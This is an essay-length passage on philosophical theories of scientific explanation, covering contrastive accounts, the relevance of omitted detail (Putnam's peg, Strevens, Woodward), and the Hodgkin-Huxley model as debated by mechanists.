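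Sober presses a similar objection with a coin that is heavily biased towards heads and lands heads. The bias explains why it landed heads rather than tails, because it helped to cause heads and helped to prevent tails. The bias is therefore part of the history of not-tails as well as the history of heads. If the difference condition applied to all contrastive explanations, it would rule out this good explanation. The question alone does not tell us whether a single cause explains the contrast or we need to compare separate histories. If Willie and Sue belonged to one gang and tossed a coin to decide who would rob the bank, that toss explains why Willie rather than Sue did it. If they never met, we have to look at their separate histories.

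His replacement covers both patterns. An explanation $X$ causally explains why P rather than Q if and only if $X$ is true, P happened and Q did not, $X$ adequately describes what caused P and what caused Q not to happen, and

$$\Pr\nolimits_X(P) > \Pr\nolimits_X(Q)$$

where $\Pr_X$ is the probability according to $X$. The biased coin passes and a fair coin fails. Syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, if only Smith had it, but not why Smith has paresis rather than being free of it, because most people with syphilis escape paresis.

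The effect of the contrast is especially clear in cases involving chance. Suppose someone picks a ball without looking from an urn that holds one green ball for every four red ones, and the ball is green. Sober thinks the contents of the urn explain why it was green rather than purple, but not why it was green rather than red. If a thousand draws produce 205 green balls and 795 red ones, the contents explain why each red ball was red rather than green, but not why any green ball was green rather than red. If the process is deterministic, a physical account of every draw could explain all the results, but it might need a thousand separate explanations and would leave out what the draws have in common.

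Sober's condition is an improvement, though much depends on the word "adequately", which he includes because not just any description of the causes will do. The condition helps determine which contrasts an explanation can handle, but not how much detail it should contain.

Lipton also explains why people use contrasts. On his view, asking why Smith has paresis is partly asking how the past would have been different if Smith had not had it. That question has too many possible answers, because there are many ways not to get a disease. Comparing Smith with Jones narrows them down by holding fixed everything their histories share, including things the person asking doesn't know about. The remaining difference is a plausible place to look for the explanation.

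A contrastive explanation can be more useful than a complete deduction. In one of Lipton's examples, a car is belching thick black smoke and God gives its owner a full set of laws and conditions from which the smoke follows. Many of those conditions are also needed for the engine to run, so removing one may leave him with a car that doesn't start. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally contains far less than the deduction, but it answers his question and is much more likely to identify what he needs to repair.

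*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) makes the idea more formal by extending Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's mathematical definition of explanation to cover contrasts. It treats "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, separately from "Why P but Q?", where both are facts.

### Whether anything can explain anything

If the questioner can choose any relevance relation, van Fraassen's theory seems to allow absurd explanations. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, made this objection by asking why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, with astral influence as the relevance relation. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as a relevant answer, and astrological theory might even favour the right date. They argued that without some restriction on relevance, for any two true statements there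 is a context in which one is the only explanation of the other.

They were not satisfied with the restrictions they found in van Fraassen, which they considered subjective. They proposed that the genuine relevance relations might depend on the branch of science and its stage of development. They also thought that any such objective restriction would be awkward for him, because he holds that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what people can observe, and that explanatory power is not a further reason to think it true. They argued that if objective relevance is needed to avoid an "anything goes" theory of explanation, then scientific theories have an objective virtue besides fitting the observations.

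Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that this objection misreads van Fraassen. He writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context then selects from the factors that science allows. Astrology is not accepted science, so he can reject the question about Kennedy just as his critics do. Lloyd and Anderson add that it is a logical mistake to criticise how his theory would evaluate answers to a question that everyone rejects. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

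This reply deals with the example, but van Fraassen is less consistent than his defenders suggest. Discussing the warped conductor, he says that if someone asks for the events leading up to the warping, even an account of witches' spells counts as relevant, because answers are evaluated later. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that excludes unscientific factors from the start. His defenders need to treat the rule as his considered view and the remark about witches as a mistake.

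A deeper disagreement remains about people whose accepted theories are wrong. Lloyd and Anderson accept that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence should not reject the question about Kennedy. Kitcher and Salmon want to say that the stars would be irrelevant whatever that person believed. Lloyd and Anderson answer that we can determine which relations are objective only by consulting our theories. This is true, but it concerns how we find out what is relevant. People once had good evidence for theories we now reject, and it seems natural to say their explanations were wrong all along, as Hempel and Oppenheim did.

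Lloyd and Anderson don't need to deny this. Their main claim is that van Fraassen's theory and one that adds Railton's ideal explanatory text would lead scientists to accept the same questions, give the same explanations and judge them in the same way. If so, the choice between the two theories depends on what one already thinks about objectivity. Both sides agree that a questioner's interests can only select from factors that are relevant on other grounds, which is enough to exclude the stars from an explanation of Kennedy's death.

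### What researchers want to know

Potochnik argues that which causes belong in an answer depends on more about the question than its contrast class. Suppose someone stirs a tablespoon of salt into a glass of water and asks why it dissolved rather than settling at the bottom. A good answer is usually that sodium, like all the alkali metals, has loosely bound outer electrons and is therefore highly reactive. But a chemist who knows all about sodium may instead be surprised because she thought she had added enough salt to saturate the water. The best explanation for her is that the glass had been standing in the sun, so the water was well above room temperature and could hold more salt. The best explanation differs between the two cases even though the explanandum, the causes and the contrast are the same.

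(The solubility of table salt actually rises very little as water warms, so the example is better as logic than as chemistry.)

Someone who thinks that contrasts alone determine which causes matter could reply that the chemist is comparing this glass with one at room temperature, which holds the properties of sodium fixed and leaves temperature as the difference. Lipton would use a second case in this way. But Potochnik, like van Fraassen, uses "contrast" for alternatives to the fact being explained, and in that sense the contrast has not changed. Whichever way we use the word, the chemist takes for granted a set of causes that the other questioner doesn't, and the wording of "Why did the salt dissolve?" doesn't show this.

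A harder case for the reply comes from biology. Harris sparrows in a single flock vary in colour from pale to dark. The colour is unrelated to strength, survival or reproductive success, but dark birds almost always displace pale ones from food. John Maynard Smith explained the variation with the Hawk-Dove model from game theory, in which aggressive "hawks" fight over food and submissive "doves" give way. In the textbook version, food is worth $V$ and an injury costs $C$, with $C$ greater than $V$. Two hawks that meet each get $(V-C)/2$ on average, a hawk that meets a dove gets $V$ and the dove gets nothing, and two doves get $V/2$ each. If $p$ is the proportion of hawks, the two strategies do equally well when

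$$p\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-p)V = (1-p)\frac{V}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{V}{C}$$

With the illustrative values $V = 2$ and $C = 8$, a quarter of the birds are hawks, and hawks and doves both average 0.75. If there were more hawks, they would lose too much from fighting each other, and if there were fewer, they would do better than doves. So the flock stays mixed, and the birds' colour works as a badge that lets them divide food with few injuries.

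This calculation assumes only that colour is heritable and leaves out how an individual sparrow becomes dark. If the same genes can produce both pale and dark birds, a biologist who studies how organisms respond to their environment would explain the variation differently. She would look for genes whose effect on feathers depends on conditions such as how many aggressive birds are in the flock. Potochnik points out that both biologists would be explaining the same thing, with the same contrast, because both want to know why the flock is mixed rather than a single shade. Yet each explanation is irrelevant to the other biologist.

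Potochnik concludes that scientists' research programme helps determine which causes they include in an explanation. By "research programme" she means their choice of phenomenon, their ideas about what kinds of causes are at work, and their methods. It can even depend on what equipment they have. Researchers do not always select the most powerful causes. Geneticists who study smoking, for example, focus on genes with fairly small effects, although they acknowledge that the availability of tobacco and social norms matter a great deal.

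One might object that the two biologists are explaining different things, since one explains why the sparrows evolved to vary and the other explains how each bird develops its colour. Potochnik replies that these descriptions only direct attention to different parts of the causal history of one fact, that sparrows evolved to develop in this way. However we word the difference, it lies in the aims of the research.

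Objectivists about explanation will say that all of this concerns communication. Salmon held that the ideal explanatory text contains everything relevant and that people's interests affect only which parts of it are salient. Michael Strevens, who also defends a causal theory, treats explanations as facts in the world that do not depend on any observer. On such views, the research programme determines which part of the explanation a scientist gives, not what the explanation is. The salt example seems to fit this view well. The chemist doesn't need to hear about sodium because she already knows about it, and Lewis counted telling people what they already know among the faults of communication in general.

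Potochnik answers that there is no way to represent the causes independently of anyone's interests. A scientist can describe a system by the features that fix its equilibrium or by the path it took to get there, and these representations are useful for different purposes even when they cover the same period. Biologists have no modelling technique for adding the developmental account of sparrows to the game-theoretic model. They could give both, but Potochnik thinks this would arguably be two explanations rather than one.

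I don't think this refutes the objectivist, who can accept two true explanations and add both to the ideal text. But "communication only" is also misleading, because a contrast can affect whether an explanatory claim is true. The 2012 chapter *Contrastive Explanation* discusses the claim that Adam ate the apple because he was hungry. We might accept this if the alternative was giving the apple back to Eve, but reject it if the alternative was eating a pear. Until we know which alternative is meant, we don't know what claim to assess. People's interests therefore help determine which question they are asking, while the causes determine whether an answer is correct. Potochnik also wants a minimum standard that an explanation must meet whatever the researcher's aims, so that interest in a cause is never enough to make it explanatory.

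### How people choose causes and judge explanations

Psychologists have found that when nobody tells people which comparison to make, they tend to name whatever was abnormal as the cause. For example, they blame a fire on a spark rather than on the oxygen in the air. In 2017 Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe predicted that this tendency would reverse when either of two causes would have been enough by itself to produce the outcome. In two studies, they found that people did then regard the abnormal event as less of a cause.

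Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas later proposed that such patterns arise because people imagine other ways things could have gone, mostly ones that are likely or close to what happened, and choose the factor most strongly correlated with the outcome across these possibilities. As a simplified example, suppose that switch A is on one day in ten and switch B nine days in ten, independently of each other, and that today both are on and a lamp is lit. If the lamp needs both switches, its correlation with A is 0.94 and with B only 0.10, so people should name A, the unusual one. If either switch is enough, the correlations are reversed and people should name B.

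These findings suggest that people supply their own comparison when a question doesn't state one, which supports van Fraassen's claim that listeners work out the contrast from context. They don't show that abnormal causes explain better. An engineer who fills a storeroom with nitrogen to prevent fires is interested in the oxygen, and she would have no reason to change her mind if everyone in a survey named the spark.

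Research on when people find an explanation complete has similar limits. According to Korman and Khemlani, Naomi Miyake showed in 1986 that people explaining how something like a sewing machine works often alternate between feeling that they understand it and feeling that they need to know more. Eventually they can't go further, because the information is unavailable or because they don't recognise what they are missing.

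Korman and Khemlani wanted to know what makes an explanation seem complete. They theorize that people imagine a causal claim as a single possible course of events, and find an explanation complete if they can fit all its claims into one such course. This predicts the preference for chains over explanations with two separate causes or two separate effects. In their first experiment, 51 people recruited online imagined that they were teachers, and each rated eight student explanations of an invented event C on the same five-point scale as in the second experiment. Two-step chains averaged 3.56, compared with 3.02 when A and B each caused C and 2.84 when A caused both B and C.

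However, the short explanation that A causes C received an average rating of 2.71, although it also describes a single course of events. With these short explanations included, the predicted difference was small and statistically unreliable (3.13 against 2.93). Korman and Khemlani therefore dropped them from the second experiment, which had 50 participants and a preregistered prediction. Chains again got the highest ratings.

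The preference for two-step chains seems real, but there may be a simpler reason for part of it. If the question is why C happened, the information that A also causes B is irrelevant, and people may have rated the explanation lower for including it. The events were also invented, so nobody could use knowledge of the subject to judge whether an important cause was missing. That knowledge matters a great deal outside the laboratory. A chemist would not find the sodium explanation more complete if it had another step, because it would still leave out the fact that the water was warm.

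People tend to judge less complete explanations to be worse, but not always. Korman and Khemlani cite a study by Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues that found a correlation of −0.65 between ratings of incompleteness and ratings of quality, which leaves more than half of the variation in the quality ratings unexplained. Some astronomers explain a wobble in the solar system by an unseen ninth planet, and Korman and Khemlani regard this as a good explanation because it accounts for many observations, even though nobody can yet say what the planet is made of.

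## Leaving out causes that make no difference

Ratings like these record what people find satisfying, which may not be what an explanation needs. Philosophers have argued for decades about what it does need, using the example of a wooden peg. A board has a 1-inch square hole and a round hole 1 inch in diameter. A cube with 15/16-inch sides goes through the square hole but not the round one. Hilary Putnam (1975) held that the sizes and shapes explain this and that a description of all the atoms in the peg and the board does not. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, notes that Putnam didn't mind whether people called the atomic description no explanation at all or merely a "terrible" one.

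The geometry is simple. The side of the cube is about 0.94 inches, so it fits the square hole. The diagonal of its face is

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\sqrt{2} \approx 1.33 \text{ inches}$$

which is too wide for the round one. The same reasoning covers pegs of other sizes. A cube of side $s$ fits the square hole if $s < 1$, and fits the round hole only if $s\sqrt{2} < 1$, which means that $s$ must be below about 0.71. Any rigid cube with sides between 0.71 and 1 inch will therefore behave as this one does, whether it is oak or brass.

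Someone who knew the position and velocity of every atom, and could calculate what they would all do, could also deduce that the peg goes through one hole and sticks at the other. But her deduction would concern only this peg, so she would not learn from it that a brass peg would have behaved the same way as an oak one. (The atoms do account for the peg's rigidity, which the geometric deduction assumes. One could squeeze a soft rubber cube of the same size through the round hole.) On Hempel's model the two deductions look equally good. Weslake raises this as a general difficulty. If explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, and several sound deductions give us equal reason to expect it, then it is unclear why one of them should explain it better than another.

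Sober thinks Putnam was too harsh on the explanation that lists the peg's atoms. That explanation at worst gives more detail than we wanted, whereas it is a mistake to say that the peg goes through the square hole because it is green, since the colour has no effect on where the peg goes. So anyone who defends leaving the atoms out needs a reason that distinguishes them from the colour.

### Removing what a derivation can spare

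Strevens's *Depth* (2008) starts from the idea that explaining something means describing how it was caused, as when we say that a window broke because a brick hit it. Strevens calls his account *kairetic*, from a Greek word for a crucial moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the account takes all the causal influences on an event from fundamental physics, then uses a procedure to pick out the ones that made a difference to whether the event happened.

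In the case of the window, the influences include the brick's mass and speed, but also the warmth of the glass, the movement of the air and the gravitational pull of a passing lorry. All of these affect exactly how the pane comes apart. The procedure begins by deriving the breakage from a description of them. The derivation has to run in the same direction as the causes, from the brick to the broken glass, so a deduction of the flagpole's height from its shadow would not count. With figures chosen only for illustration, the premises might be that a red brick of 2 kg hit the pane at 10 metres per second while a lorry was passing, and that a pane of this kind breaks under any impact of more than 30 joules. The energy of the brick is

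$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 \times 10^2 = 100 \text{ joules}$$

so the window breaks.

Next, we try removing each premise. The derivation still works if we delete the lorry and the colour of the brick, so they made no difference. It fails if we delete the brick's speed, because a brick resting against a window doesn't break it. But we can replace the exact speed with "faster than about 5.5 metres per second", since a 2 kg brick carries more than 30 joules at any such speed. If we weaken the premise any further, the conclusion no longer follows. What is left is roughly that a heavy object hit a brittle pane hard, which is close to what people say when asked why a window broke.

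The result depends on the explanandum. If we want to know why the window broke into exactly these pieces, we have to put back the warmth of the glass and the precise speed, and perhaps even the lorry. The procedure also supplies the standard of relevance that was missing when we applied Craver's view to the two accounts of the coffee. Suppose the explanandum is that the coffee is within one degree of 70°F after four hours in a 70°F room. At the same illustrative rate of cooling as before, even coffee that started at 212°F would be only about half a degree warmer than the room by then, so we can weaken "it started at 170°F" to "it started as a liquid". The procedure would leave nearly the same explanation as the short answer about the coffee.

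Strevens uses the same idea to defend false assumptions in science, on the ground that they concern only factors that make no difference.

### Why the remaining causes must resemble each other

The procedure described so far can weaken an explanation too much. A sonic boom can also break a window, so we could weaken "a brick hit the pane hard" to "a brick hit the pane hard or a sonic boom struck it", and the premise would still guarantee that the window breaks. We could go on to add falling branches and gas explosions until the explanation amounted to "one of the things that break windows happened". By the rules above, this would be a better explanation than one that mentions only the brick, even though it helps nobody.

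Strevens therefore requires an explanation to be *cohesive*, meaning that all the ways its premises could be true must be similar by the standards of fundamental physics. A slightly heavier or faster brick breaks a window by much the same process, but a sonic boom breaks it by a different one, so Strevens excludes the premise that joins the brick and the sonic boom with "or". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Depth* summarizes the procedure as a search for the causal model with the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy.

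Some such requirement is needed, but it is hard to say when a set of processes is cohesive. Strevens holds that aircraft wings of different materials and flexibility are close enough to share an explanation of lift. But suppose Billy and Suzy throw similar rocks at a bottle, and Billy's arrives a moment earlier and shatters it. Strevens has to deny that these two processes are cohesive, because otherwise Suzy's throw would count as a cause of the shattering. Both verdicts may be right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably asks for a principle behind them. Most scientists also know little about how their explanations connect with fundamental physics, so it isn't clear how they could check whether a set of processes is cohesive.

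Another objection is that some respected generalisations hold for very different systems. Biologists apply the same predator-prey equations to lions and zebras as to spiders and flies, and physicists use a technique called renormalisation to show why magnets and fluids behave alike under certain conditions. Strevens answers that scientists may take part of the causal story for granted, as a *framework*, and explain the rest. An ecologist can presuppose that predators somehow catch prey and explain the rise and fall of the two populations. The cohesion requirement doesn't apply to what she presupposes. But Strevens accepts that her explanation is not very deep by itself, and that she could in principle deepen it by describing how the predators catch their prey.

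Potochnik replies that the biologists who use the equations seem content with them as they are. This isn't decisive, since they could be too easily satisfied. Strevens is right that when very different systems follow one rule, it is natural to wonder whether this is a coincidence. That is a reason to look for an explanation of the rule, but it doesn't show that an explanation of a fall in zebra numbers is any worse for using the rule.

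### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward's interventionist account dispenses with derivations from fundamental physics. It requires a true causal generalisation and a statement of the actual conditions:

$$Y = f(X), \qquad X = x$$

Together these must yield the actual value of $Y$, and the generalisation must also give the value that $Y$ would have taken if someone had intervened to change $X$. Woodward calls questions about such alternative values "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and he uses them to test whether a factor is relevant. The pills that John Jones takes fail this test, because he would not have become pregnant even if he had not taken them.

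A better explanation usually answers more questions about what would happen if conditions were different. The electric field at a distance $r$ from a long straight wire is $\lambda/(2\pi r\varepsilon_0)$, where $\lambda$ is the charge per unit length and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. This formula alone shows that the field would be half as strong at twice the distance. Someone who derives the formula from Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two charges, can also work out the field for a loop or a flat sheet. Neither the formula nor the derivation needs to include the wire's colour, because changing it would not change the field.

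A generalisation's range of *invariance* is the range of interventions under which it stays true. Hooke's law, that a spring exerts a force proportional to how far it is stretched, holds only until the spring deforms or breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds for a far wider range of masses and distances, but fails where the effects of general relativity become large. On Woodward's account, neither has to hold everywhere to explain something, whereas Hempel required explanations to include laws.

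Some generalisations hold up better than others when background conditions change. This is usually called stability, and it doesn't always favour leaving things out. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, compare two cases. In the first, Mary has a gene that leads people to take risks, and she goes bungee-jumping. "The gene causes risk-taking" is more stable than "the gene causes bungee-jumping", because the second is false of people who live nowhere near a suitable bridge. In the other case, John has heart disease and high cholesterol. The more stable claim is now the more detailed one, that high levels of *low-density* cholesterol cause heart disease, since the high-density kind is largely harmless. The claim about risk-taking holds in more circumstances than its rival, which Blanchard and colleagues call breadth. The claim about low-density cholesterol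 holds in the same circumstances as its rival but states one of the conditions that matter, which they call guidance.

So an interventionist needs a way to tell details like the bungee from details like the type of cholesterol. Woodward's answer, in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, is a relation he calls *conditional irrelevance*. He says we may replace many lower-level variables $m_i$ with a few upper-level variables $M_j$ if, once we fix the values of the $M_j$, no further change to the $m_i$ compatible with those values would change the explanandum.

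This separates the atoms from the green paint. Repainting the peg never affects whether it fits. Moving its atoms can, for example by making the peg wider, so the atoms are relevant. But if we hold fixed the size, shape and rigidity of the peg and the board, no rearrangement of the atoms changes which hole the peg goes through. Sober had pointed out that the peg would still have fitted if its paint had been different and its dimensions the same, and that this is equally true of its atoms. He took this as a warning against the test, because the atoms and the paint are obviously not alike. Woodward can accept the warning, since in his terms the paint is irrelevant unconditionally, while the atoms are irrelevant only if the dimensions stay the same.

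Conditional irrelevance requires that every variation in the atoms that leaves the peg's size, shape and rigidity unchanged also leaves the result unchanged. This is a stronger requirement than that pegs with different atoms can have the same size and shape. Whether it is met depends on what is being explained, since the atoms matter a great deal to why the peg floats. Conditional irrelevance can also be partial. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's work, describes cases where the higher-level facts make only some of the lower-level details irrelevant.

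### The pigeon that pecks at red

In 1992, Stephen Yablo gave a related argument for omitting detail. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. It seems better to say that it pecked because the card was red than because it was scarlet, though both are true. Yablo's reason is that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect. Being scarlet is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card, and being coloured is not specific enough, because it would have ignored a blue one.

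Woodward adapted the idea to his own account. A good description of the cause conveys the conditions under which the effect would and would not have occurred, and conveys nothing else. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this condition does not favour red over scarlet. It depends on what we compare scarlet with. If the alternative is "not scarlet", the explanation fails, because some cards that aren't scarlet are red and the pigeon would peck at them. But suppose the alternative is cyan. Then there are two possible causes and two possible effects, and they match perfectly:

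| Description of the card | Pigeon pecks | Pigeon does not peck |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Scarlet | Cyan |
| General | Red | Not red |

One could reply that the first row leaves out most of the possibilities, such as crimson and green. Franklin-Hall thinks this reply leads to the opposite problem. If an explanation should cover every possibility, "red" is also too narrow, because the pigeon might have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with an electrode. The best explanation would then be that it saw red *or* received food *or* felt a tickle *or* had an electric shock to the brain. This is the same problem as in the sonic boom example. Strevens has a vague rule against such combinations, but Woodward lets almost anything that can vary count as a cause.

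Franklin-Hall and Weslake also argue that, if explanations are better when they answer more what-if questions, the most detailed one should always be the best. For example, a car accelerates because the driver presses the pedal. An explanation that also describes the engine answers all the questions that this simple one does, as well as questions about what would have happened if a part of the engine had failed. By the same reasoning, an explanation that also described the atoms in those parts would be better still.

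In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) revises his account of proportionality in response. On the revised account, a description is better if it gives more of the information about what the effect depends on, so contrasting red with not-red is better than contrasting scarlet with cyan. He also distinguishes variables from their values. A card cannot be both red all over and green all over, so these are values of one variable. But an experimenter can show a pigeon a red card *and* tickle it, so the colour of the card and the tickling are separate variables, and we shouldn't combine them into one with "or". If we want to explain pecking in general, we can list both. But if a particular pigeon pecked only because it saw red, the tickling it never received is arguably irrelevant.

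This is a good answer to the problem of overshooting. Woodward, who returned to the subject in a 2021 book, has a more limited reply to the charge that interventionism favours the lowest level. Where the upper-level variables make the details irrelevant, adding the details explains nothing more about *that* explanandum. He adds that writing down an explanation is different from claiming that physics could in principle provide one, and that nobody can write down the atomic explanation of most things. But he also says that proportionality was meant for choosing among explanations none of which comes from fundamental physics, for instance between one that cites the rate at which a neuron fires and one that cites the exact timing of its pulses. He argues that it would still be useful for this even if his critics were right about fundamental physics. At most, then, conditional irrelevance shows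 that an explanation in terms of the peg's dimensions is as good as one in terms of its atoms. Including the atoms adds nothing about which hole the peg goes through, but it still has to be shown that including them makes the explanation worse.

### Whether omission improves an explanation

Sober thinks that including causes that make no difference does no harm, and that how much detail to include is a matter of taste. Suppose two pegs and their boards differ in their atoms. The geometrical explanation unifies the two cases by giving similar effects similar causes. The atomic explanations show how the cases differ, and some scientists would find that more illuminating. Unity is often a reason to *believe* a theory, because unified theories tend to predict better than disunified ones that fit the data about equally well. But here we already accept both kinds of explanation, so Sober sees no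 objective reason to prefer the unified one.

Bradley, in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, goes further and argues that adding information always improves an explanation. The apparent exceptions come from confusing the particular facts in an explanation with the general link from facts of that kind to the explanandum. Suppose that Bob coughs at a concert and the conductor is annoyed, as he would have been if anyone had coughed. "If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" entails "If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", but not the reverse, so leaving Bob out makes the link *more* informative. When we state the particular facts, however, naming Bob adds information, because "Bob coughed" entails "someone coughed", but not the reverse. According to Bradley, the best explanation is that Bob coughed and that anyone's cough would have annoyed the conductor.

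This seems right about the link, and it clears up much of the puzzle. The short accounts of the peg and the coffee were good because they conveyed how little the outcome depended on, which is itself information. But Bradley's view of the particular facts has a strange consequence. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, and Bradley accepts that this explanation improves if we add that he held the cup in his left hand. To defend this, he imagines someone who believes that a god called Dexter gives an antidote to everyone who drinks with the right hand. She needs to hear about the left hand before she can understand why Socrates died.

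The defence isn't convincing. The woman's belief in Dexter is false, and the hand that held the cup had nothing to do with the death. Telling her about the hand removes her puzzlement without correcting her mistake. If false beliefs could make a fact explanatory, the position of the stars would help explain Kennedy's death to an astrologer.

Irrelevant details can also mislead. Clarke (2015), in *The explanatory virtue of abstracting away from idiosyncratic and messy detail*, imagines that Eve hallucinated because she took more than 1,000 mg of mescaline. If we say that she hallucinated because she took that much mescaline and is a lawyer, both facts are true, but we wrongly suggest that her profession made a difference. Clarke therefore counts this explanation as incorrect. The harm comes from what the listener will infer, so we could avoid it by adding that her profession didn't matter.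 Similarly, a full list of the peg's atoms would be tedious but not misleading if we added that only its size, shape and rigidity affect which hole it fits. Omission is therefore an easy and reliable way to show what makes no difference, but not the only way.

### Smoking as a test

Sober's best case against Putnam is smoking. Smoking causes lung cancer, and scientists who want to know why look for the carcinogens in the smoke. Suppose that every cigarette contains one of two carcinogens, $A_1$ or $A_2$, and that they are found nowhere else. A smoker's probability of cancer is then an average over the two:

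$$\Pr(\text{cancer} \mid \text{smoker}) = p_1 \Pr(A_1 \mid \text{smoker}) + p_2 \Pr(A_2 \mid \text{smoker})$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of cancer for people who inhale each one. If $p_1$ is 0.20, $p_2$ is 0.05 and 60% of smokers inhale $A_1$ (figures for illustration only), the average is 0.14. For a patient who inhaled $A_1$, "she smoked" gives a probability of 0.14 and "she inhaled $A_1$" gives 0.20. Sober adds that the two carcinogens might tend to cause different tumours, which respond to different treatments. It would be absurd to call the chemical explanation terrible because it is less general.

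Sober is right about this, but the example doesn't show that we should treat the peg's atoms like the carcinogen. Once we have fixed the fact that the patient smoked, changing the carcinogen from $A_1$ to $A_2$ still changes her probability of cancer. The carcinogen is therefore not conditionally irrelevant, and by Woodward's standard we should include it, just as we should say which kind of cholesterol John has. But once we have fixed the dimensions and rigidity of the peg and board, changing the atoms doesn't change the outcome. This difference between the two cases doesn't depend on anyone's taste, though taste, or at least interest, does affect what people choose to explain.

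(Real tobacco smoke contains dozens of carcinogens, and smokers inhale them together, so the choice between one carcinogen and another is less sharp than in Sober's version.)

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ were equal, the carcinogen would be irrelevant to whether a given smoker develops cancer. A health minister could then ignore it when explaining why smokers get more lung cancer than other people, but an oncologist would still need it to explain why her patient had one type of tumour rather than the other.

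## How much detail about mechanisms an explanation needs

Biologists often explain things by looking inside them, and philosophers called the new mechanists, Craver among them, have built a theory of explanation around this practice. They hold that we explain how a system does something by describing its *mechanism*, the organised parts whose interactions produce the phenomenon. In a heart, for example, the chambers and valves work together to pump blood. But parts have parts of their own, so the new mechanists need to say how much detail about these an explanation must include. Much of the debate has been about a single model of how a nerve cell fires.

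### The Hodgkin-Huxley model

The action potential, the pulse that Craver's lecturer was explaining, is a brief spike in the voltage across the membrane of a nerve fibre, or axon. It occurs when a stimulus pushes the voltage past a threshold. The giant axon of the squid is wide enough for an electrode to run along the inside, and Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, used it to work out the current through each square centimetre of membrane:

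$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + \bar g_K\, n^4 (V - V_K) + \bar g_{Na}\, m^3 h\, (V - V_{Na}) + \bar g_l (V - V_l)$$

Here $V$ is the difference between the voltage and its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge as a capacitor does. Potassium ions carry the second current, sodium ions carry the third, and chloride and other ions carry the fourth, a small leak. Each of these three ionic currents is a conductance (how easily the ions cross the membrane) multiplied by a driving force (how far the voltage is from the value at which that current would stop). The leak's conductance is constant. For potassium and sodium, $\bar g$ is the maximum conductance, and $n$, $m$ and $h$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of it is available at a given moment.

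After a stimulus, $m$ rises quickly and lets sodium in, which pushes the voltage up further. Then $h$ falls and shuts the sodium off, while $n$ rises more slowly and lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. Each variable has an equation of the same form. For potassium it is

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha_n(1-n) - \beta_n n$$

where the rates $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ depend only on the voltage.

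Hodgkin and Huxley found the rates with a voltage clamp, a device that supplies whatever current will hold the membrane at a chosen voltage. To separate the two main currents they also made recordings in sea water with choline in place of sodium. In one axon they followed the potassium conductance at twelve different voltages. It rose after a delay, but when they returned the voltage to rest it fell without one. A fourth power behaves in this way. If $n$ climbs as $1-e^{-t}$, then $n^4$ stays almost flat at first, whereas if $n$ decays as $e^{-t}$, then $n^4$ is $e^{-4t}$ and drops at once. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted the delay better, but they didn't think the improvement worth the complication. They then chose the best-fitting time constant for each voltage, calculated the rates, pooled the results from several axons and looked for simple formulas that ran through the points:

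$$\alpha_n = \frac{0.01\,(V+10)}{e^{(V+10)/10}-1}, \qquad \beta_n = 0.125\,e^{V/80}$$

In their convention, $V$ is negative during excitation, the reverse of modern practice. At rest, where $V$ is 0, these rates make $n$ settle at 0.32, so $n^4$ is 0.01 and the membrane has 1% of its maximum potassium conductance. At $V = -100$ millivolts, $n$ settles at 0.96 and the conductance reaches 86% of the maximum.

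Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations without using a recording of a spike. When they solved the equations step by step, they got the shape and height of the spike, its speed along the fibre, and the period afterwards when a second spike is harder to trigger. The threshold was about 6 millivolts in the calculation and about 8 in the experiment. The calculated exchange of potassium was too large, which they could not satisfactorily explain.

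Hodgkin and Huxley claimed much less about the membrane, whose thickness and composition nobody then knew. They wrote that the fourth power would make sense if a potassium ion could cross only when four particles had moved into place, with $n$ as the proportion of particles in position. They offered this as an illustration and warned that it was unlikely to be correct. Equations of a very different form could probably have worked as well, so the success of theirs was no evidence for the particles. But they thought they had established that simple changes in permeability in response to voltage are "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had modelled.

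### The model as a sketch

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) puts more weight on the disclaimers about the Hodgkin-Huxley model than on the claim of sufficiency. He uses it to illustrate ways in which a model can be useful without explaining. A model may only summarise data or conjecture how something might work. It may also be a *sketch*, which describes some of a mechanism but leaves gaps, often behind a filler word such as "processing".

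The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ reproduce the effect of voltage on conductance, but Hodgkin and Huxley could not say what in the membrane produced it. Biologists later found that the ions pass through channels, proteins with a pore that opens and closes. The potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens, so the four particles were a good guess, though the subunits do not cross from one side of the membrane to the other as Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined the particles doing. Craver holds that the model became an explanation of the action potential only when biologists discovered such molecular mechanisms.

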